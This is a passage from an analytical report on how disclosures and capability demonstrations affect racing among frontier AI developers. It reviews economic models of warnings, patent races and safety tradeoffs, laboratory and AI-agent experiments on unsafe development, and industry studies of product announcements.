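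A gets a benefit b from warning, which combines its own interest in avoiding the accident with any outside reward, such as a subsidy or publicity. Warning also takes effort, since A has to check the evidence and remove details that would help attackers. This effort varies from case to case and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and C, which is 12 in the example. If B speeds up, A loses H if A is advanced and L if it isn't. H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a lead to lose. In the example, H is 3 and L is 1.

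### How often a warning leads to pursuit

Suppose B speeds up after a warning with probability x. A warns if the cost of warning is below b minus the loss it expects from B speeding up, which is Hx if A is advanced and Lx if it isn't. Among laboratories that have found a danger, the share that warn is therefore (b − Hx)/C for advanced laboratories and (b − Lx)/C for the others.

If q is no higher than u, B never speeds up. Even if every laboratory with a danger to report did so, a warning would not make B sure enough to speed up. Pursuit would make B's position worse, because it would discourage advanced laboratories more than others from sending warnings, leaving fewer of them among the senders.

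If q is higher than u, B can't simply ignore warnings. If it did, advanced and other laboratories would warn equally often, so B would be 70% sure that a sender was advanced and would do better to speed up. When b is 4, B can't always speed up either. If it did, an advanced laboratory would warn only if its cost was below 1, while any other would warn if its cost was below 3. B would then be only 44% sure that a sender was advanced, and speeding up would lose it money.

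The only stable outcome is in between, where pursuit is just common enough to leave B exactly at its threshold:

q(b − Hx) / [q(b − Hx) + (1 − q)(b − Lx)] = u

Solving for x gives x = b/b†, where

b† = H + (1 − q)u(H − L)/(q − u)

In the example, b† = 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2)/0.1 = 6.6. When b is 4, a warning leads to pursuit with probability 4/6.6, or 60.61%. When b is 6.6 or more, enough advanced laboratories warn, even though they are certain to be pursued, that B always speeds up. In general, a warning leads to pursuit with probability min(1, b/b†) when q is above u, and with probability zero otherwise.

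The probability can also represent differences between rivals, some of which can speed up more cheaply than others. This interpretation doesn't require a company to choose its research schedule at random, which no company does. Ding analyzes this version too, and most of the results still hold.

### Silence, rewards and accident risk

Ding compares different values of b and then adds a confidential channel that lets A report to defenders without B finding out. The table gives the results for the example.

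| | b = 4 | b = 7 | b = 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn publicly | 18.2% | 33.3% | 21.0% |
| Advanced laboratories that report confidentially | – | – | 10.3% |
| Other laboratories that warn publicly | 28.3% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 60.0% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| Chance that a public warning leads to pursuit | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
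| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 | −0.1593 |

The first three rows count only laboratories that have found a danger. The changes in accident probability are small partly because few projects lead to a warning, about 4% in the first column.

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often, so defenders hear least from the laboratories that are furthest ahead. When b is 4, a laboratory that isn't advanced will spend 3 to publish a warning, but an advanced laboratory with the same evidence of danger will not.

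Rewards for reporting lead to more warnings but also to more pursuit after each one. As b rises towards 6.6, B's belief about the senders stays at 60%, because B responds to the extra advanced senders by speeding up more often, which deters some of them from sending warnings. Between b = 4 and b = 7, the share of all projects that end in a warning followed by pursuit rises from 2.6% to 7.7%. An official who checked only whether warnings were accurate and how advanced their senders were would see no sign that the race had got worse.

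The most reassuring result is that when a warning brings A no outside reward, A's choice to publish it is evidence that it made the shared accident less likely. A then gains only if the warning reduces the chance of the accident, so it publishes only when the help to defenders outweighs the risk from pursuit. In the example, defenders' work lowers the accident probability by 3 percentage points and certain pursuit raises it by 4, so a warning is worthwhile if the chance of pursuit is below 75%. With no outside reward, the chance of pursuit is only about 11%.

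A modest reward works even better, because A ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. In the example, accident risk is lowest when b is about 2.5. Above 4.95, public warnings do more harm than good. Bobtcheff also supports a moderate subsidy in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, which models companies competing to be first to invest in a risky project. In that model, policies that push every company to disclose may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

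Ding's guarantee doesn't hold when there are outside rewards such as publicity. The Mythos warning brought Anthropic plenty of publicity, so the company's willingness to publish it doesn't prove that the warning did good or that it did harm. Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing" has some merit here, because the more a warning is worth as marketing, the less we can infer about its effect on safety from the decision to issue it.

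When b is very small, the model has a second possible outcome in which nobody warns. Every laboratory stays silent because it expects B to treat any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding thinks this outcome is unstable because less advanced laboratories have the most to gain by warning, and B should realise that.

### The case for confidential channels

A confidential channel produces a much better result in the example, even though Ding assumes that it reaches fewer defenders and lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. The chance that a warning leads to pursuit falls from 60.61% when the warning is public to 8.33% when it is confidential. Accident probability falls by 0.1593 points instead of 0.0244, more than six times as much.

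Pursuit falls because an advanced laboratory can now report confidentially instead of warning publicly. In the example, a laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 units of benefit but avoids the expected loss from pursuit, which is 3x. If x were above 0.25/3, or 8.33%, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories not worth pursuing, and B would stop responding to them. If x were lower, every advanced laboratory would warn publicly, and B would have reason to pursue more.

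The number of reports also rises, but most of the improvement comes from the drop in pursuit. Net of pursuit, each public warning lowers accident risk by 2.67 points, up from 0.58. A subsidy also becomes safer. If both channels pay the same reward, raising it doesn't make one more attractive than the other, so it doesn't increase pursuit per warning.

With the same figures, letting A report only confidentially would lower accident probability by 0.125 points, which is better than allowing only public warnings but not as good as allowing both. Compulsory publication would be worst, raising accident probability by 0.2 points. B would know that laboratories weren't choosing whether to report, so it would be 70% sure that a sender was advanced, and it would always speed up. These rankings depend on invented numbers, and a public warning could do better than a private one if it reached far more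 defenders.

The channel must also stay confidential, which may be hard to guarantee. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour. In Ding's model a leak would be especially damaging, because only advanced laboratories use the confidential channel when a public one is also available. A rival that learned of a private report would know that the sender was advanced, but would be only 60% sure after a public warning.

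### How well the model fits 2026

The warning in Ding's model contains no direct information about performance. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits the Mythos announcement worst, because Anthropic published benchmark results and OpenAI didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger alone. Ding acknowledges this and deliberately leaves out performance figures to test whether a warning alone would be enough to cause pursuit.

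Suppose that in the example b is 4 and every warning also includes performance figures that reveal whether A is advanced. B then always pursues advanced laboratories and never pursues others. Only 8% of advanced laboratories with a danger to report would warn, compared with 18% before, while the share for others would rise to 33%. Accident probability would fall by about 0.048 points, roughly twice as much as when B has to guess. Performance figures therefore don't necessarily make warnings more dangerous overall, but they give the leading laboratories a strong reason not to warn.

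Anthropic, which was clearly advanced, published both the danger and the figures. In Ding's model, an advanced laboratory gains nothing by letting people know how advanced it is, but customers, investors and recruits all favor laboratories they know to be advanced. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons companies hold capability demonstrations and probably underestimates how often an advanced company will publish.

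The model also treats B purely as a follower. A warning may give a rival that is nearly level, as OpenAI was in April, little information that it can still act on.

B can only speed up its research or leave it unchanged. Because B can't hold a demonstration of its own, the model can explain pursuit but not a series of escalating announcements. Ding also cautions against counting every response as pursuit. OpenAI's expansion of trusted access on 14 April gave defenders better tools but did not by itself amount to faster research.

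Ding cites Navier–Stokes as a documented case of a company reacting to news of a rival's progress. The model may explain why the clearest case came from harmless mathematics. A proof about fluids carries no warning of danger, so the extra 3 units of accident harm disappear, and B would need to be only 30% sure that A was advanced, instead of 60%. If the model is right, companies that take the shared danger seriously would pursue harmless achievements more readily than dangerous ones.

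### When disclosure discourages a rival

News of progress can also make a competitor give up. Ding contrasts the warning model with two others from 2026. Kocourek and Kováč study when a company can discourage its rival from continuing by revealing its progress. In the model by Shao and colleagues, reaching a milestone shows that the project is feasible, which encourages a rival, and that the company's lead has grown, which discourages it. Companies disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

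*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), an earlier version of the first model, describes two companies that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each company chooses how hard to work at every moment, and doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A company's optimal effort is proportional to how much its next breakthrough would improve its prospects.

First suppose that both companies can see each other's progress. With a prize of 1, a cost parameter of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, Kocourek's equations give these efforts:

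| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Company with no breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Company with one breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

A company with no breakthrough yet works less hard when its rival gets ahead, because a first breakthrough would only bring it level with a competitor that might win at any moment. Companies work much harder when they already have one breakthrough and their rival catches up, because waiting has become too risky.

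Now suppose breakthroughs are secret unless a company decides to prove it has made one. Revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival that is behind, but spurs on one that is level or becomes level later. Revealing it also puts the company at a disadvantage, because the rival will keep its own progress secret from then on.

How these effects balance depends on how hard the research is. Kocourek measures difficulty by what the project would be worth to a company with no competitor. If this value is below about 26% of the patent's value, the research is so hard that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time, and the first company to make a breakthrough reveals it immediately. If it is above about 35%, the rival will probably catch up soon, and companies don't reveal breakthroughs. Between these thresholds, companies sometimes reveal and sometimes wait.

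According to Ding, a warning would have the opposite effect if B could no longer catch up with an advanced laboratory, because learning that A was advanced would then make speeding up less attractive to B.

Kocourek's results suggest that a company won't necessarily chase a leader just because it can still win. A company one breakthrough behind can still win the patent, yet it slows down when it learns that its rival is ahead. For the company to speed up, the news must also increase what it gains by hurrying, as it does if a market is about to settle on one supplier and latecomers will find no customers left.

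Hostility between the competitors also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to use a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A capable state facing a very hostile rival may use it while still behind.

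OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the evenly matched companies in Kocourek's model than like a leader and a straggler. News of one company's success should therefore make the other try harder. A smaller developer might respond to the same news by working on something else. Companies rarely announce that they have given up on a project, so the public record is likely to overstate how much demonstrations spur rivals on.

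Deterrence also can't explain why a company would answer a demonstration with one of its own. In Kocourek's model, a company never reveals its progress after its rival has done so, because this would only make the rival work harder. Yet OpenAI released its VP ≠ VNP proof on the same day as Anthropic. A company that answers publicly is probably trying to impress someone other than its rival, or to secure its share of the credit.

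Kocourek assumes that a company can prove its success without giving away any technology, as SpaceX does when it launches a rocket in public. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) instead assumes that disclosure gives technology away. A company that announces it has finished the first stage of a project secures the value of that stage, but its competitor may then be able to start on the second. The announcement can therefore help a rival catch up, whether or not it encourages the rival to try.

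### Whether it is safer for rivals to know where they stand

A company in a race can also become more dangerous by spending less on safety, without speeding up its research. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model and includes the original as a special case.

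In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two competitors, which they take to be states, try to build a powerful technology. Each starts with some capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. A disaster hurts both equally. A number called enmity measures how bad each considers losing to a rival that avoids disaster. Near 0, losing this way is hardly bad at all, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

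In the original model, the better performer always wins. If both developers know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.9 is completely safe. With a lead of 0.1, its safety level is only 0.11, so the chance of disaster is 89%.

If each competitor knows only its own capability, it can't react to a close rival in this way. Its safety level depends on its own capability, and disasters come mostly from races between two weak competitors. When capabilities vary widely, such races are less common than races between closely matched competitors, so secrecy is safer. For example, if each capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 and enmity is 0.9, the formulas give a 27% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 13% when they are private.

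Emery-Xu and colleagues allow luck to affect who wins. They define a race's decisiveness as the extent to which performance, rather than luck, determines the winner. When decisiveness is low, a small lead barely improves the odds of winning, so cutting safety to gain one isn't worth the risk. Competitors become more careful as decisiveness falls, and closely matched ones that know each other's strength do so fastest. Public knowledge of each side's strength can then become safer than secrecy, because it still stops competitors that are far apart from racing needlessly. In one example, this happens when decisiveness falls below 6, the level at which a competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

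A small lead is probably worth more in some AI contests than in others. The first company to prove a famous theorem gets most of the credit, even if a rival was close behind. But a company with the best coding model may lose its customers a month later, when a rival releases a better one. By this reasoning, revealing that two developers are nearly tied is more dangerous when they are competing to be the first to achieve something famous than when they are competing for ordinary sales.

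Knowing a rival's progress makes competitors race less when they can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

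If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and they can slow down to let safety research keep up. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint works partly because a company that sped up would soon see its rival do the same.

Secret research weakens this threat. Suppose companies that do safety research advance at half their top speed. If one company secretly raced at full speed for six months before its rival noticed, it would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh therefore argue that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them. A public demonstration is a poor substitute because the company chooses what to show, and showing one system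 doesn't prove that it has no better one.

### Immediate publication by everyone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that developers would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable.

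Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. For N competing laboratories, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. κ measures how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain. The first term is Nr instead of r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term represents the attraction of beating the others.

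With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3%. A laboratory will therefore wait another month only if the delay lowers the cumulative danger by at least 0.083 on Gan's scale. If a common rule set one pace for everyone, the laboratories together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025, because none of them would fall behind the others.

Immediate publication lowers each laboratory's requirement to the same 0.25%. Every laboratory has every finding at once, so none can get ahead, and the term for beating the others disappears. They all work from the same technology, so any research that makes it arrive sooner increases the danger for everyone in the same proportion. A laboratory can no longer get the full benefit of its own speed while bearing only a third of the added danger.

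In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while at the coordinated pace it takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. But the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

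Real publication would fall short of Gan's ideal. A delay of even a few months would give the publisher a head start, research kept private would restore the incentive to race, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. The only danger in the model is also that AI systems escape control. Immediately publishing a method for finding software flaws would help criminals as well as competitors, so the result is a poor guide to demonstrations of dangerous capabilities.

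Ding and Gan reach opposite conclusions largely because they mean different things by disclosure. In Ding's model, the rival learns that it may be behind but gets nothing that would help it catch up. In Gan's model, rivals get the findings themselves, so nobody is behind. Competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model see the gap between them once, before they choose how careful to be, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other and respond to what they see.

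Most demonstrations in 2025 and 2026 were of the kind Ding describes, with performance figures added. They showed what a system could do but not how to build it. When OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, rivals could read the theorems but could not use the unreleased model that had produced them. Rivals therefore had a reason to hurry, but they did not have the shared technology that would have made hurrying pointless.

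A leader could also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

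## Experiments on how competitors react to each other

Economic models disagree about what a competitor does when it learns that a rival is ahead. In Ding's model the competitor may speed up, while in Kocourek's a company that is behind works less hard. Researchers can test this with volunteers who, unlike frontier developers, can be put through the same race many times, under fixed rules and with every move recorded.

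### A race between safe and unsafe development

The closest experiment to an AI race is Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. Players could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

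The player who got further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more per round than safe development, whatever the rival did. But a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk losers did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

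Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted.

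The table compares the participants' choices with what a pair could expect to earn in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both always play safe | Points each if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

At the highest risk, two safe players would earn almost nine times as much as two unsafe ones, yet participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time. One reason may be that the rules give a large reward for a tiny lead. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that single choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

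The higher figure for the 10% group is also hard to interpret. The researchers ran the three groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex.

### What predicted unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They used logistic regression, in which a positive coefficient means a factor is associated with higher odds of an unsafe choice.

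Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest model is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to about 65%. An unsafe choice in the first round also predicted later ones, but the coefficient of 0.217 would raise a 50% chance only to about 55% and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

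The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%. This applies only when both players chose safe development in the previous round. If the participant had just played unsafe and the opponent safe, the model's other terms reverse the sign, and being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler version of the model, with a single effect of position across all rounds, shows no clear effect.

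Even if people who fall behind in this game do take more risks, fear may not be the reason. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is going to lose anyway can play unsafe without risking one and earn more in every round.

All three findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose what to look for after seeing the data, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. The fullest model has ten coefficients besides those for participants' backgrounds. If none of these factors mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the 5% significance threshold about 40% of the time. The response to the opponent remains significant after correcting for ten tests, but the effect of falling behind doesn't.

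The response to the opponent also looks weaker in the type of model the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may therefore arise only because some pairs played unsafe more than others throughout. The response to the opponent is still the best evidence from this experiment that people imitate a rival's risk-taking, but it needs to be confirmed with new participants.

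### AI agents in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) recalculated the human results from the public data and got almost identical coefficients. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the data came from the same participants. They also had AI models play the game against copies of themselves.

The models behaved very differently from one another. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. People did so 56% of the time. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for people. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was its position in the race, and for two Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

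Pham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was responding to the level of risk, although it too had seemed to be copying its opponent. It played unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when the risk was high. Both players were the same model facing the same risk, so their moves matched without either reacting to the other. This is a small example of the reflection problem, and the researchers could recognise it only because they knew the risk both players faced.

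In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the researchers told it to be a risk-taker, it played unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues think the reversal is probably because players who had already taken more risks were more likely to be in the lead. The human data have the same problem, since nobody assigned positions at random.

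These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave. Changing the instructions from the most cautious personality to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may also not have followed the game properly. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

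### Do people try harder when they fall behind?

Unsafe development costs nothing up front in Fernández Domingos and Han's game, although research usually has an upfront cost. Several experiments have tested whether people who are behind will pay to catch up.

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a patent-race model by the economists Harris and Vickers. Contrary to the model, leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap didn't turn the race into a near-monopoly. Tied competitors invested more near the end, as predicted, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race progressed.

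*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a later laboratory experiment, found that tied players made the most effort, leaders came next, and followers made the least. The order is the same in Kocourek's model when each company can see the other's progress.

Followers also tended to give up in an experiment in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025), where 180 students bid in two stages for a prize of 20 dirhams, about $5. The higher total bid won, but both players paid what they had bid. The regression implies that, when students could see each other's exact first bids, a student who had bid nothing would drop out about 48% of the time if the rival had bid half the prize's value, compared with 18% if the rival had also bid nothing. Trailing students were less likely to drop out the more they had already bid, by about seven percentage points for each tenth of the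 prize's value, although they couldn't get that money back either way.

So people who fall behind seem to get discouraged when catching up is expensive, and they may take more risks if doing so costs little. If companies behave similarly, a developer that is well behind is more likely to respond to a demonstration by publishing what it has with less checking than by starting a costly research programme.

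### What competitors can see

Goel and colleagues also varied what students learned about their opponent's first bid. Every student played five rounds under each of four rules. One rule revealed the exact amount, two revealed only whether it had reached 5 or 10 dirhams, and the last revealed only who was ahead. The rule made no detectable difference to total bids. Under every rule, the two players together bid about 7–9% more than the prize was worth. Except in practice rounds, students always learned something about their opponent, so the experiment doesn't compare disclosure with secrecy.

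Two studies have compared contests with and without a leaderboard. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025) studied a contest with a fixed deadline in which players pay for each attempt and the best attempt wins. In theory, a public leaderboard can lead to fewer attempts and a worse winning result, and their laboratory experiment largely supported this. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) made the comparison in student prediction competitions. According to Goel and colleagues, the two studies reached contrasting results, so it isn't clear whether seeing a rival's score generally makes people work harder.

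Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested what happens when competitors can see each other's methods as well. On TopCoder, a programming contest platform, 733 people signed up for a two-week contest to write a program that analyses genetic sequences. Boudreau and Lakhani divided them into three groups of similar skill. One group could read every submitted program immediately, another could read none until the end, and the third could read them from the second week.

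| | Programs secret | Open from second week | Programs open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Copying was common in the open group. Of the 33 people who submitted something, 30 had looked at other people's programs, viewing 34 on average. They reported working about 10 hours each, compared with 14 in the secret group. Fewer people also took part, so the open group worked only about half as many hours in total, but it produced a much better program. The benefit was mainly in the top scores, since the median score was slightly lower than in the secret group.

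Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one contest under each rule, so an unusual participant or a lucky early idea could have affected a whole group. Chance alone would also produce a difference in participation this large about one time in nine. The difference in submissions is far larger, but visibility may not be the only reason for it. In the open group, the organisers gave half the prize money to people whose earlier programs the winners had used, which changed the reward for winning.

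Even the secret group could see everyone's scores and rankings, so its members were much like frontier developers, who see what a rival's system can do but not how to build it. The contest therefore shows what might change if developers also published their methods. It doesn't show what would happen if they stopped holding demonstrations. Gan's model predicts that sharing findings would reduce the effort developers put into capabilities and slow progress. In the contest, participants did put in less effort when methods were shared, but the best result improved. Sharing methods for a dangerous capability could therefore advance it even if developers put in less effort.

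### From volunteers to companies

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Someone who would risk a £2 prize might be far more careful with a company's reputation, or far more aggressive if winning were worth billions of pounds. Companies also make decisions through managers, researchers and lawyers who may disagree. Such a group could stop a rash response that one person would make in seconds, or agree to one that no member would have chosen alone.

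A more serious problem for studying demonstrations is that the players couldn't choose what to reveal. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, the computer showed each player the other's moves after every round. Players couldn't hide a success, exaggerate it or delay revealing it, and they had no customers or investors to impress. They also saw when a rival took a risk. A real developer announces what its model can do but rarely which tests it skipped, so its competitors have to guess how much risk it took.

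The game's setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk. A cyberattack using a dangerous model would mostly hurt other people, so a company has less reason to hold back than the players did.

### A direct test of imitation

To test imitation directly, researchers would have to show a competitor's demonstration to some rivals and hide it from others at random. For example, they could pair small teams of programmers and give them several days to find flaws in practice software. Each team could decide when to announce a finding and how much to check it first. Independent judges would award money to the teams whose announcements impressed them most.

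In some pairs, each team would see its rival's announcements immediately, and in the others only after the contest. If the teams with immediate access made announcements sooner, checked less or switched to the same kind of flaw as their rivals, seeing the announcements must have caused the difference. The other pairs would show how often two teams make similar announcements by chance or because they have the same tools.

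A third set of pairs could learn about an equally impressive finding from a team in a different contest, not competing for the same money. If teams copy only to learn what is possible, they should respond to that finding about as strongly as to one from a direct rival. A much weaker response would be evidence of rivalry. The researchers could also let teams choose between several equally good ways of presenting a finding, because technical progress would not easily explain why teams copied an arbitrary choice.

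Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30% of teams would make an announcement within a day of their rival's even if they hadn't seen it, and copying raised this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 160 pairs in each of the three sets, or 480 in total. That is nearly three times as many as Fernández Domingos and Han had, and professional programmers cost far more than online volunteers. AI agents would be cheaper, but the experimenter's instructions could easily affect them more than a rival's announcement would.

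## What studies of other industries show about announcement races

Unlike the players in the experiments, companies decide for themselves what to announce, and researchers have spent decades studying how competitors react. How far the results apply to AI depends on whether the industry studied shares four features with frontier AI development: there are few developers, they can see each other's results, announcements cost them little, and a lead can disappear within weeks. Of the cases here, only the rivalry between chip makers AMD and Intel clearly has all four.

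### When companies answer an announcement

Companies often announce a product before they can sell it. *New Product Announcement Signals and Incumbent Reactions* (Robertson, Eliashberg and Rymon, 1995) describes a field study among managers in the United States and Britain that examined when established companies react to such announcements, how aggressively, and in what way. The factors studied included the company's commitment to that type of product and the patent protection available. A company that depends on one product can hardly ignore a challenge to it, and a patent may prevent the most direct response, launching a similar product.

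By this reasoning, frontier developers should react readily. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on their models, and no patent stopped OpenAI from matching Mythos Preview's hacking skill within weeks. Google has less at stake because it also has a large advertising business, but it too reacted quickly at the 2025 Olympiad.

The strength and speed of a company's reaction to a competitor's launch seem to have different causes. *Launch decisions and competitive reactions* (Hultink and Langerak, 2002) found that companies reacted more strongly to launches they perceived as hostile or committed, and more quickly to launches they perceived as consequential. If AI developers behave the same way, a warning that a model will transform cybersecurity should bring fast replies even from rivals that don't feel attacked. Anthropic's offer of $100 million in free use, which looked like a serious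 commitment, should have made the replies stronger.

Managers' perceptions are useful evidence about motives, but they make cause and effect hard to separate. A manager whose company responded aggressively to a rival's launch may remember the launch as hostile because of that response.

### Announcing a product that doesn't exist

A company can announce something it hasn't built and may never build, which the software industry calls vaporware. Sometimes the company is honestly too optimistic about its schedule, and sometimes it is bluffing to keep a competitor out of the market.

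Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, model an established company that faces a possible newcomer. The company can bluff, keep quiet about a product it plans, or announce its plans truthfully. An announcement may attract customers early, but the newcomer may also learn from it that the market is worth entering. A company that is good at forecasting the market keeps quiet if it would gain little from customers and tells the truth if it would gain a lot. Truthful announcements can therefore make sense even if nobody punishes a bluff.

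Frontier developers gain a lot from early publicity, so the model predicts that those with good forecasts will be open about their plans. The model fits these developers imperfectly because OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, and because its newcomer chooses how much research to do, not whether to make its own announcement.

Investors give companies another reason not to bluff. In *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001) used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with what it would probably have been without it. They found that investors valued only announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse.

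If investors treat AI the same way, a developer gains more from a demonstration than from a promise. But a developer can provide real evidence of an ability long before it has a product to sell. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts were evidence of what its model could do, although customers couldn't use it. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, researchers can run the same kind of event study on their demonstrations.

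### Disk drives and drug discovery

A rival's announcement matters more if it changes what other companies research. Two 1990s studies looked for signs of racing in research and reached very different conclusions.

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) studied computer disk drive makers and found that companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. This remained true after Lerner allowed for technological opportunities, shortages of finance, and companies entering and leaving the industry. The effect was weaker among companies that made drives for their own use, and when there were many new entrants. Both exceptions support the idea of a race, since a company has less reason to watch a particular rival if they don't compete for the same customers or if it has many other rivals.

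The followers may not have been reacting to the leader, though. A company that has just taken the lead has usually just launched a new drive, and it may not have another ready for a while, whatever its competitors do. Established companies also adopted new technology later than newcomers. Igami estimated, using data on drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, that at least 51% of this delay came from their reluctance to take sales away from their own older drives. That reluctance probably matters less in AI, where developers replace their own models every few weeks.

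Drug discovery looks much less like a race. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal records from 10 major pharmaceutical companies, covering more than 17 years. The records were detailed enough to compare how much different companies invested in the same area of research. If the companies had been responding to each other, when one invested more, the others should have too.

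Cockburn and Henderson found that investment was only very weakly correlated across drug companies. Even this correlation didn't hold up once they accounted for technological opportunity, and changes in investment weren't correlated. The companies apparently responded to the same scientific advances and demand for treatments. An outsider who saw several of them working on the same disease could easily have concluded that they were copying each other. Outsiders are in the same position with AI developers because they can't see the developers' internal budgets.

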